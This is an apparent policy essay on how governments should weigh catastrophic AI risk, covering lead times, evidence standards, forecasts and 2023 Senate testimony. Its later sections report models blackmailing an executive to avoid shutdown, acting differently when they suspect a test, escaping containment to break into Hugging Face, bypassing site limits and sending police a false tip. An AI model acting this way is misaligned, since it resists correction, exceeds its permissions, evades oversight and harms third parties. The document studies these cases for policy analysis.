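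Baum accepts the far-future argument and has often made it, but doubts that it will move most people. Baum surveyed eight kinds of global catastrophe to see which precautions depend on that argument, and found that few do. Almost all identifiable risk could arise in the near future, so people alive now have their own reasons to reduce it. Some precautions also have benefits unrelated to catastrophe. A better public health system, for example, is worth having even if no pandemic could end civilisation. Others fit into work that institutions already do.

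Counting only people alive today still undervalues some measures. The clearest example is refuges in which a few survivors could wait out a disaster and later rebuild, because these would save only a small share of the present population. Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments should count what citizens would willingly give for the sake of future generations. An average of $5 from each American would provide $1.65 billion a year.

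Longtermism also changes which risks a government puts first. If only living people count, killing all 9 billion of them is less than twice as bad as killing 5 billion. To a longtermist it is vastly worse, because 4 billion survivors could recover. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5 percent, but the chance of one causing an existential catastrophe at only 0.1 percent. A longtermist government would therefore move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. Counting lives saved also gives no weight to a disaster in which AI systems take permanent control but nobody dies.

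The most expensive precautions are also excluded. Baum thinks that giving up a technology such as AI may sometimes be justifiable only by its far-future benefits. Shulman and Thornley reply that the extra spending would achieve little, partly because precautions overlap. In their example, an engineered pathogen poses a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe. Safer research would halve this risk, and so would a system for detecting outbreaks early. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but adding the other removes only a further quarter of a point.

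For AI, their reply depends on the cheap measures working. If safety research does not produce a reliable way to control very capable systems, the remaining options are to slow or stop development. Both are expensive, and a government that counts only the lives of people alive today will be more willing to risk continuing.

### Six years to prepare, two years of warning

When a government should start depends partly on how long it needs to prepare. Suppose it needs six years to pass a law, staff a regulator and develop reliable tests, and that clear warning comes two years before the danger. If it waits for the warning, people will be unprotected for the first four years of the danger. To be ready in time, it must start four years before the warning comes.

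The gap in protection is the preparation time minus the warning time. If preparation takes six years and the warning comes two years ahead, people are unprotected for four years. If an emergency programme could do the work in three years, the gap would shrink to one. If officials spent two years disputing the warning before starting the six-year programme, it would grow to six. With six years of warning there would be no gap, and a government that waited for the warning would be less likely to waste money on the wrong preparations.

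Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, compare AI to climate change, which governments took decades to acknowledge and confront. They think decades could be too long for AI, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. The second claim holds for a research programme or a team of inspectors, but it is much less obvious for a law that stops people from using something valuable.

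Experts also disagree about how much warning to expect. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will affect the world much as earlier technologies did. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, disputes this, especially the idea that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Slow adoption would give governments time to notice how customers misuse a system, but would help less if the system did its damage from inside the laboratory, before it was sold.

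A government could also try to get its warning earlier. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, is sceptical of doomsday claims, but in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* proposed an institute modelled on the search for extraterrestrial life. Its staff would define general AI, develop tests for it, alert the world if anyone built it and prepare a response plan. The proposal is modest and does not assume that general AI is near. But a warning that comes only once general AI exists may be too late for any immediate danger. In the six-year example, the gap would then be the full six years, less any time the response plan saved.

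The lead-time argument is weakest where it assumes that people can prepare usefully so far ahead. Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is strongest here, because six years of work on the wrong problem would leave policymakers no better prepared. The objection applies much less to some kinds of preparation, since a regulator will need technical staff and the legal power to inspect laboratories whatever form the danger takes. But detailed rules for a particular kind of system may be useless by the time they are needed.

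### Failures that leave no second chance

Much of safety law responds to accidents and other harm that has already happened. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, describes how this worked for pollution. People put millions of dirty cars on the road and only then began to clean them up. Supporters of regulation often lose the first political fights but win later, as the damage grows and engineers find cheaper ways to prevent it. Parson counts this as a success only if nature does not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime.

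Bengio and colleagues fear that people will not have time to catch up with AI. In their account, a system pursuing a goal its developers never intended might copy itself to servers around the world, as computer worms do. It might acquire money and human allies, and exploit flaws in the software that runs banks, armies and governments. If it did this skilfully enough, people would learn what had gone wrong too late to correct it.

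The argument for acting early assumes that smaller failures will not come first and teach people what they need to know. In aviation and nuclear power, they did. Parson observes that the worst accidents in these industries are too rare for most operators ever to see one, but that operators track minor failures carefully and build in several layers of protection. People could learn in a similar way from the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped containment, since they survived it and could study it. It is uncertain how far such lessons carry over, because a sufficiently capable AI system, unlike a faulty aircraft, might try to look sound during an inspection.

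Past scares can also mislead. Omaar recalls the fear that CERN's Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. It did not, and Omaar thinks halting physics research because of that fear would have been misguided. Parson is less sure what such outcomes prove. He considers the colliders alongside early experiments in splicing DNA, which scientists suspended in the 1970s while they assessed the danger. In both cases experts satisfied themselves that the work was safe and went ahead. Nothing terrible happened, but that does not show whether they judged well or were lucky.

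### Rules written too soon

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young enough to control easily, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. By then companies, workers and customers have come to depend on the technology. Opponents of early AI laws can cite the dilemma because it says the harms are poorly understood early on, and supporters can cite it because it says control is harder later.

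Early rules sometimes set the wrong standard. In the 1930s, regulators relied on one prominent expert on lead, whose findings resulted in a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Parson notes that when legislators made clumsy attempts to ban cloning and stem cell research, researchers easily got around them. He expects similar trouble with AI because the term covers so many different activities. A rule written for "AI" may apply to harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

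Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge wanted governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, to keep several technical options open and to avoid commitments that they cannot make in small steps. He did not conclude that governments should wait. His advice suggests that AI laws should include review dates and thresholds that a regulator can change. It also gives governments a reason to be careful about the technology itself, because no later decision can correct the mistake if a developer releases a system that nobody can recall or shut down.

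Parson thinks high-stakes technologies may need early controls, possibly including limits on research, provided regulators can tighten or loosen them as they learn more. He acknowledges that this would shift power from elected legislators to technical experts, and make it harder to hold regulators to account or to give companies a fair way to challenge them.

Bengio and colleagues propose laws that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities. Strict requirements would begin at once if progress is fast and relax if it is slow. Legislators who disagree about how fast AI will progress could then vote for the same bill. But they would still have to choose in advance the capabilities that trigger the law, and the house-cleaning robot that some researchers suggested in 2016 would have been a poor choice. Bengio and colleagues also say that tests can sometimes reveal a dangerous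 capability but cannot reliably rule one out, so they want large safety margins.

### Measures that pay either way

An official can support a no-regret measure without taking a view on most of these disputes. The White House's 2016 "same policies" argument had the same advantage. Baum recommends starting with such measures because they require the least sacrifice. For example, concern about other technologies can justify a general system of technology regulation that also covers AI. An AI system designed to be reliably friendly to people would be useful even to someone who had never worried about catastrophe.

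Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, by which they mean spreading defences across society so that safety does not depend on a single barrier. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they warn that policymakers who don't invest heavily in resilience may later have to resort to extraordinary measures, such as trying to stop AI from spreading, which would be more burdensome and less effective. They therefore argue for early action even though they reject the probabilities, and they disagree with Bengio and Hinton mainly about which actions to take early.

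No-regret measures may not be enough, because officials choose them for the benefits they bring without a catastrophe, not for how much protection they would give in one. Better hospitals and more secure software would help against an engineered pathogen or a wave of cyberattacks, but they would do much less against an AI system that could outwit the people in charge of it. Calling a measure no-regret also doesn't prove that it is. Someone has to show that its everyday benefits alone exceed its cost, including whatever else the same money and staff could have done.

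### The cost of delayed benefits

Stronger measures may delay things people want. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of technologies that would improve and extend their lives, including cures for diseases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

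These losses belong in the same calculation as the lives saved. Suppose AI would improve medicine enough to save 50,000 American lives a year, and a safety rule would delay this by one year but remove a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. If that risk is 0.1 percent, the rule saves 33,500 expected lives, fewer than the 50,000 lost to the delay. If the risk is 1 percent, the rule saves 335,000, far more than the delay loses. The rule breaks even at a risk of about 0.15 percent. With a delay of one month, about 4,200 lives would be lost, and the rule would save more than that even at a risk of 0.1 percent.

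Advocates can reduce the delay to medical advances by proposing a narrow rule. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to scrutinise the few most powerful systems most closely and to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research. This works well if most of the medical benefit comes from specialised tools, but if it comes from the most powerful general systems, the rule delays the cures along with the danger.

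Advocates also point out that, unlike extinction, a delay is temporary. That does not help a patient who dies during the delay. A longtermist can treat one year as minor compared with 10 quadrillion future lives, but it matters more to someone who counts only people alive today. Shulman, Thornley and Baum have made the case for safety research easier to accept by leaving distant generations out of it, but leaving them out also makes it harder to justify slowing AI down.

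## What evidence can be shown for a harm that has not happened?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count, as there are with plane crashes. Advocates offer policymakers indirect evidence: what experts believe, how quickly capabilities are growing, how models behave in laboratory tests, what has already gone wrong on a smaller scale, and how governments treat other dangerous technologies. These support different parts of the argument. A steep rise in test scores, for example, may show that AI will soon be able to do something dangerous, but not that it will do so.

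### The evidence dilemma

The 2025 and 2026 editions of the international report (Bengio et al.) describe an "evidence dilemma". AI changes faster than scientists can study its risks. A government that acts on limited evidence may impose useless or harmful rules, but one that waits for strong evidence may leave people unprotected when the harm arrives. The 2025 edition gives the example of students using AI to cheat, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. An education ministry that had asked for data just before that year would have found almost no such cheating.

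The 2025 edition also describes two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments can decide in advance which findings will trigger which measures, or require developers to show evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. Under the second approach, the developer has to wait if nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, whereas under most existing law the public takes the risk.

### How much proof should a law require?

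Opponents of AI regulation often say that policy should be "evidence-based". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for instance, published an article called "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that a very high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect unprecedented or diffuse risks, because only harms that are easy to measure and have happened before will meet it. Companies also hold much of the evidence and can choose what to disclose. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation.

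Casper and his co-authors want the first AI laws to produce evidence, and do not conclude that governments should regulate on a hunch. They list 15 goals for these first laws, including registers of powerful models, independent assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 co-authors defended evidence-based policy in "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy", published in *Science* the same year. They want scientific understanding, not hype, to guide the law. They also want the law to help produce evidence faster, through testing before release, monitoring afterwards and legal protection for outside researchers who probe a company's models. Narayanan, the Princeton sceptic, is one of the co-authors.

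The two groups mostly agree, then, on the next round of legislation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for Governor Gavin Newsom, also argues that evidence should include more than harm that has already occurred. It accepts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison, and points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do great damage. That damage was easier to predict than harm from AI, because physicists understood the bomb well before they tested it.

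The two groups would probably disagree about what to do if the evidence stays ambiguous. A disclosure law does not determine whether a government should stop a developer when half the assessors are alarmed and the rest are not.

### What experts believe

Advocates often start with surveys. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about the long-run effects of advanced AI. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

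That is good evidence that the worry extends beyond a few campaigners, but poor evidence that the chance is 5 percent. Answers in the same survey depended heavily on wording. Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2047. When they asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the median was 2116, 69 years later.

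Experts also disagree with skilled forecasters. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median among "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other but hardly changed their estimates. AI experts are not necessarily experts on how societies survive disasters, and the superforecasters' skill at predicting elections and wars may not carry over to a technology with no precedent.

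Personal estimates such as Hinton's 10 to 20 percent are even weaker as measurements. A legislator can learn from such an estimate that a well-informed person is seriously worried, but the reasons behind it are more useful than the number because a sceptic can examine them.

### Capability trends

Fox suggests in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that a policymaker with time to follow only one indicator should arguably choose a chart maintained by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, then finds the length of task at which a given model succeeds half the time. This puts very different models on one scale. The best models of 2023 could manage tasks that take a person a few minutes, and Fox describes later models that manage tasks that take a person eight hours or more.

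Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models master most tests too quickly for anyone to draw a long trend line through any one of them. The chart solves this problem, but the same article warns that many readers wrongly took METR's original study as confirmation that general AI would arrive within five years. The tasks are self-contained and have answers that a grader can check, while much of people's work is not self-contained and has no such answers. The chart also measures only ability. An agent that can work alone for a day is more useful and potentially more dangerous, but the danger also depends on what the agent does.

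### Forecasts and outcomes

Policymakers can at least check whether people's past predictions about AI were right. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company heads were slightly too optimistic, as events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

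| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
| AI scores 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI completes three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | Reached in April 2026 |
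| OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics around 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

The researchers' worst forecast was for mathematics. They were asked about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions each with a $1 million award. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, 28 years before the median forecast date, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

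These five failures are not independent. Todd traces many of his misses to one mistake. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and his forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend continued, so he predicted too little progress on several questions. Someone who had guessed that it would continue would have looked prescient on all of them.

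Forecasts about AI's effects on society have been less accurate. In 2016 Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. They did not, and Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports a projection that the profession will grow by about 26 percent over the coming decades. Hinton now says he was wrong because cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and because he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans. Todd, however, correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

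Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted very fast AI progress have been right, but that the upheaval that was supposed to follow has not yet come. The case for catastrophic risk requires both fast progress and large effects on the world, since a system has to do more than pass tests before it can harm millions of people. The lack of upheaval so far is still only weak reassurance, because a system that escapes control or helps someone make a weapon could do harm before customers adopt it.

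Sceptics have also been wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims that general AI is imminent, argues that such projections were "widely off the mark". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he also quotes the essayist Casey Mock's judgement that nearly all the doomers' predictions have been wrong. But in 2025 Marcus dismissed former Google head Eric Schmidt's forecast of rapid progress in mathematics as "pure fantasy", and the forecast came true little more than a year later.

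### Was 2016's "decades away" wrong?

In 2016 the White House committee put general AI at least decades away. Only one decade has passed, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong. In a debate published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. That would be 24 years after the committee's report and consistent with its forecast. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance that AI will improve itself past every human expert before 2029.

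Most of the committee's critics, including Critch, worked from a similar timetable, so both sides may have overestimated how long they had. That error would matter more for the officials, because their whole policy depended on having decades to spare. Even Erdil's 20 percent is far too high for a government to plan as though nothing could happen before 2029.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

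Until 2026, outsiders had to judge the pace of AI research mainly from models that companies had already released. From August to late October that year, Anthropic gave METR's researchers access to internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and let them interview staff. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

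The estimate rests largely on an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for further uncertainty, METR's researchers said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though they were very unsure of that number.

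Anthropic's staff gave more dramatic answers in informal polls, with some estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and a company does not speed up as much as each employee does. If programmers write code ten times faster but still wait a week for an experiment to finish, most of the gain disappears.

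The estimate could be too high, since the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also soon be out of date if AI takes over more of the research. METR saw no obstacle likely to stop progress within 12 months, but it had little confidence in that finding because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the work.

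Faster AI progress gives governments less time to respond. If a government needs six years to prepare and expects two years of warning, doubling the speed of progress would cut the warning to one year and widen the gap in protection from four years to five.

A doubling in speed does not measure danger, however. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It added that those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then.

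Readers also have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Casper and his co-authors described this situation, in which the company with the best evidence decides how much of it the public sees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that they give it free access to models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks the likely result is that everyone dies, endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company and read everything. A sceptic who wants better evidence has just as good a reason to ask for that.

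### Laboratory tests

Researchers can also put a model in an invented situation and see what it does. In *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, 16 leading models from several companies acted as an email assistant at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the assistant learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs.

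The result shows that a model can behave this way without anyone telling it to, but not how often a model would do so at a real company. The researchers had deliberately closed off the gentler options, and they knew of no comparable case in real use. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, compares such work to the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. The ape researchers read too much into striking anecdotes and often lacked proper controls, and Summerfield's team see the same habits in studies of scheming AI.

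A reassuring test result can mislead too. In a further version of the experiment, Claude first had to consider whether the situation was real. It used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The difference does not prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour. But if models behave well when they suspect a test, a clean laboratory record is weaker evidence of how they will behave elsewhere.

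### Comparisons with aircraft, reactors and medicines

A rare disaster is hard to rule out even with perfectly realistic tests. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean tests, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion conversations.

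Aviation regulators want any failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take a single aircraft some 340,000 years of flying, so engineers instead estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of parts with the number of independent backups. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown in much the same way. Nobody has such failure rates for the parts of a neural network, so policymakers can learn from the comparison what standard of safety the public expects elsewhere, but not how far AI falls short of it.

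Medicine is the usual precedent for making companies prove that a product is safe before they sell it. The comparison is limited because an AI system, unlike a drug, might act differently when it is being tested. The history is also awkward for advocates of early action, who want lawmakers to require such proof for AI before a disaster happens. The US Congress began to require evidence that medicines were safe in 1938, after a toxic one had killed more than 100 people.

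### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The models went unnoticed for days. Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, stresses that OpenAI had chosen to run the test without the usual safeguards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that the event was "very weird and unprecedented".

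OpenAI first treated the Hugging Face incident mainly as a security problem. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, it explains that it later came to see the intrusion as the work of models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. It calls this the most severe activity of its kind that it has found in its models so far.

Senators from both parties demanded information. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an inquiry in September and accused OpenAI of redacting important details. On 29 September a legal advocacy group sued in California for an order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's computers. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports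 that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the breach was serious.

Other companies then reported their own breaches. In July, Anthropic described three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests, and in September it described a fourth. Someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, while Claude had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation.

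In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases in which Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted forms it should not have. US government agencies ran some of the sites. The company judged the impact minimal and briefed the White House. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports. In one case, Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone. The police had marked the tip as spam, but they called the two months it took the company to find and report it "unacceptable".

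The measured rate of such behaviour depends on which records are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the first three serious cases came from a scan of about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, or one case in 47,000. The company later searched about 481 million records of all kinds and found only the four cases it already knew of, or one in 120 million. A campaigner could accurately quote the first rate, and a company the second. The first is closer to what a regulator needs, because most of the 481 million records come from situations in which a model had little chance to break into anything. Neither rate predicts how often a more capable model would do it.

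### From an escape to extinction

The incidents strongly support some claims that advocates had made for years. Capable models will sometimes break through limits to finish a task, even when nobody has asked them to. Developers can fail to contain them and take days or months to notice. As Branch argues, AI systems already do such things, so policymakers now only have to ask whether existing safeguards are good enough. The incidents are also a good argument for laws that make companies report such events, since nearly everything the public knows about these cases began with a disclosure by the company responsible or by one of its victims.

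The claim that AI could cause human extinction goes much further. Bengio and colleagues list three conditions for a loss of control. The Hugging Face models had the opportunity and showed some of the tendency, but they lacked the ability to keep people from finding and stopping them. Nothing OpenAI has reported suggests that the models were trying to harm anyone or could have withstood a determined effort to shut them down. To kill everyone, an AI system would also need to keep operating while people fought it, gain the means to kill on a huge scale and defeat every defence. The incidents provide almost no evidence about whether an AI system could do these things.

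Sceptics can add that ordinary carelessness explains much of what happened. OpenAI left safeguards off, and a faulty set-up put Anthropic's models online. Better procedures might have prevented both incidents. Advocates can answer that careless people will also be in charge of much more capable systems.

How far an incident should change someone's mind depends on how surprising it would have been if AI were on a safe path. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 1 percent chance that AI will cause human extinction, and that an escape like this is three times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that is not. The legislator should then raise the estimate to about 3 percent. A colleague who also started at 1 percent but thinks the escape is only 1.2 times as likely should raise it to about 1.2 percent. The two could disagree about that ratio even if they agreed on every detail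 of what happened at Hugging Face.

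## How have witnesses made and answered the case before legislatures since 2023?

At two US Senate hearings on AI in 2023, senators questioned witnesses in seven-minute turns and asked more about elections, jobs and copyright than about catastrophe. The witnesses made their longer arguments in writing, where senators could not interrupt to ask what a phrase meant.

### Altman and Marcus, May 2023

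On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law with Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), begins with remarks written by ChatGPT and played in a software clone of the voice of the chair, Richard Blumenthal.

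Altman did not mention extinction in his opening statement, but Blumenthal quoted his earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence is probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered about jobs without correcting him. Marcus told the senators that he didn't believe unemployment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had yet to say what was. Altman then said he feared that his industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and that this could happen in many ways. Two weeks later he signed the statement on extinction risk.

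Altman was more specific about the rules he wanted. Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that "a berserk wing of the artificial intelligence community" might kill everyone, and to name two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed an agency that would license any development effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape, and audits by outside experts. When Senator Mazie Hirono pointed out that labelling AI-generated images did not require a licensing scheme, Altman agreed. He said licences were for later systems approaching general AI, and that "this may take a long time".

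Marcus expected general AI to take longer still, and told the senators it was not close, "maybe let's say it's 50 years". Most of his examples came from existing chatbots, including one that had invented a sexual harassment allegation against a law professor. But he too wanted a safety review before release, modelled on how the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. He also wanted an agency that could recall products, and money for research into short-term and long-term safety.

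A legislator could therefore support a licence without deciding whether Altman or Marcus was right about the future. But the two men would have written different laws. Altman's licence would apply only above a threshold of capability, which could exempt every existing chatbot. Marcus wanted someone to check anything a company planned to offer to 100 million people.

Montgomery opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and said existing regulators already had authority in their own fields. Senator Lindsey Graham, who compared AI to nuclear power plants, could not see how anyone could call a technology transformative and still think it needed no agency. Senator Chris Coons objected that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Hirono asked how a law could sort AI by its use when the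 same tool can write a joke or help commit election fraud.

Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with the Senate to regulate them. He summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". But he doubted that Congress could respond quickly or expertly enough, since the founders had designed the Senate to slow things down.

### Amodei, Bengio and Russell, July 2023

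Ten weeks later the same subcommittee heard Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.: Principles for Regulation*, 2024). All three had already signed the extinction statement, and the panel included nobody who disputed it.

Amodei sorted the risks by when they might arise. He said that bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems, and that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. In the long term, autonomous models might threaten humanity itself, and he thought this might not come much later than the biological danger. His opening statement focused on the biological risk. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months and found that AI could already supply some of the specialised knowledge needed for a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably.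 He expected it to supply the rest if progress continued.

This was a shrewd choice for senators. A biological attack involves a human enemy and falls under national security, so a senator can worry about it without believing that a machine could have goals of its own. Amodei asked for secure supply chains for chips and models, mandatory tests before release, and funding for the science of testing, including for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

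He also told Senator Josh Hawley that he would aim to have restraints in place by 2025 or 2026, with "some chance" that 2024 would be necessary, and that otherwise "we're going to have a really bad time". No such catastrophe has followed. That counts against the alarm in his answer more than against his forecast, which was about what AI would be able to help people do. Anthropic had already put safeguards on its own models, so the absence of an attack does not show that AI never became capable of helping with one.

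Bengio said he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could be a few years or a few decades away. The shorter end of that range worried him because governments would need more than five years to prepare. He asked for licences and audits, research into safe methods, and a network of secure laboratories to develop defences against rogue AI. He wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable.

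He also told the senators that, by his calculations, the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. If he was right, such regulation would remove 99 percent of the risk, and be worth about ten times as much as a policy that removed a tenth of it. But he did not explain the calculations, and an effect that large needs more support than a passing remark.

In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio explained the danger by comparing AI goals to contracts. Nobody can write a contract that covers every circumstance, so the other party can keep to its letter and still defeat its purpose. People who set goals for AI have the same problem. A system may also try to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not then achieve its goal. The contract comparison suits legislators, who spend much of their working lives closing loopholes.

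Bengio then asked whether it would be impossible for a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, or pay people to do things for it. It is hard to call any of these impossible. But possible events can still be extremely unlikely, and his questions do not help a senator judge how likely these are.

Alan Turing, the founder of computer science, warned in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. Russell joked that the response had been like answering an email from aliens announcing their arrival with "Humanity is currently out of the office." He wanted a kill switch for any system that copied itself or broke into other computers. Three years after he testified, OpenAI's models broke into another company's computers. He also wanted people to have the right to know whether they were talking to a machine, and a ban on algorithms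 that decide to kill people.

Russell's most useful proposal was to let a regulator take a product off the market until its maker proved that a fault would never recur. The company would then have to spend its own money on understanding the product. Private investors were putting roughly $10 billion a month into companies trying to build general AI, far more than any government could spend on studying its safety. Russell denied any real trade-off between safety and innovation, but Amodei said more candidly that important trade-offs existed in many areas.

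### What the senators did with the warning

Blumenthal told the witnesses that their testimony reinforced his constituents' fears of an out-of-control machine. His first question was about the 2024 election, because there was "nothing better than an election to focus the attention of Congress".

Later he said all three witnesses seemed to agree that superhuman AI was not decades away but "perhaps just a couple of years away". None of them had said that. Amodei's two to three years referred to biological weapons. Bengio had given a wide range, and a witness who does that should expect listeners to remember the more frightening end. Bengio answered that it could take a few years but also a couple of decades, because nobody can predict research.

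Hawley said the "true nightmare" was instead a world in which a few corporations controlled AI and became governments unto themselves. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, asked what would happen to the supply of chips if China invaded Taiwan, and read out the hourly wages, between $1.46 and $3.74, of Kenyan contractors who had screened violent text for ChatGPT. He did not dismiss the more distant danger, but he put workers, children, consumers and national security first.

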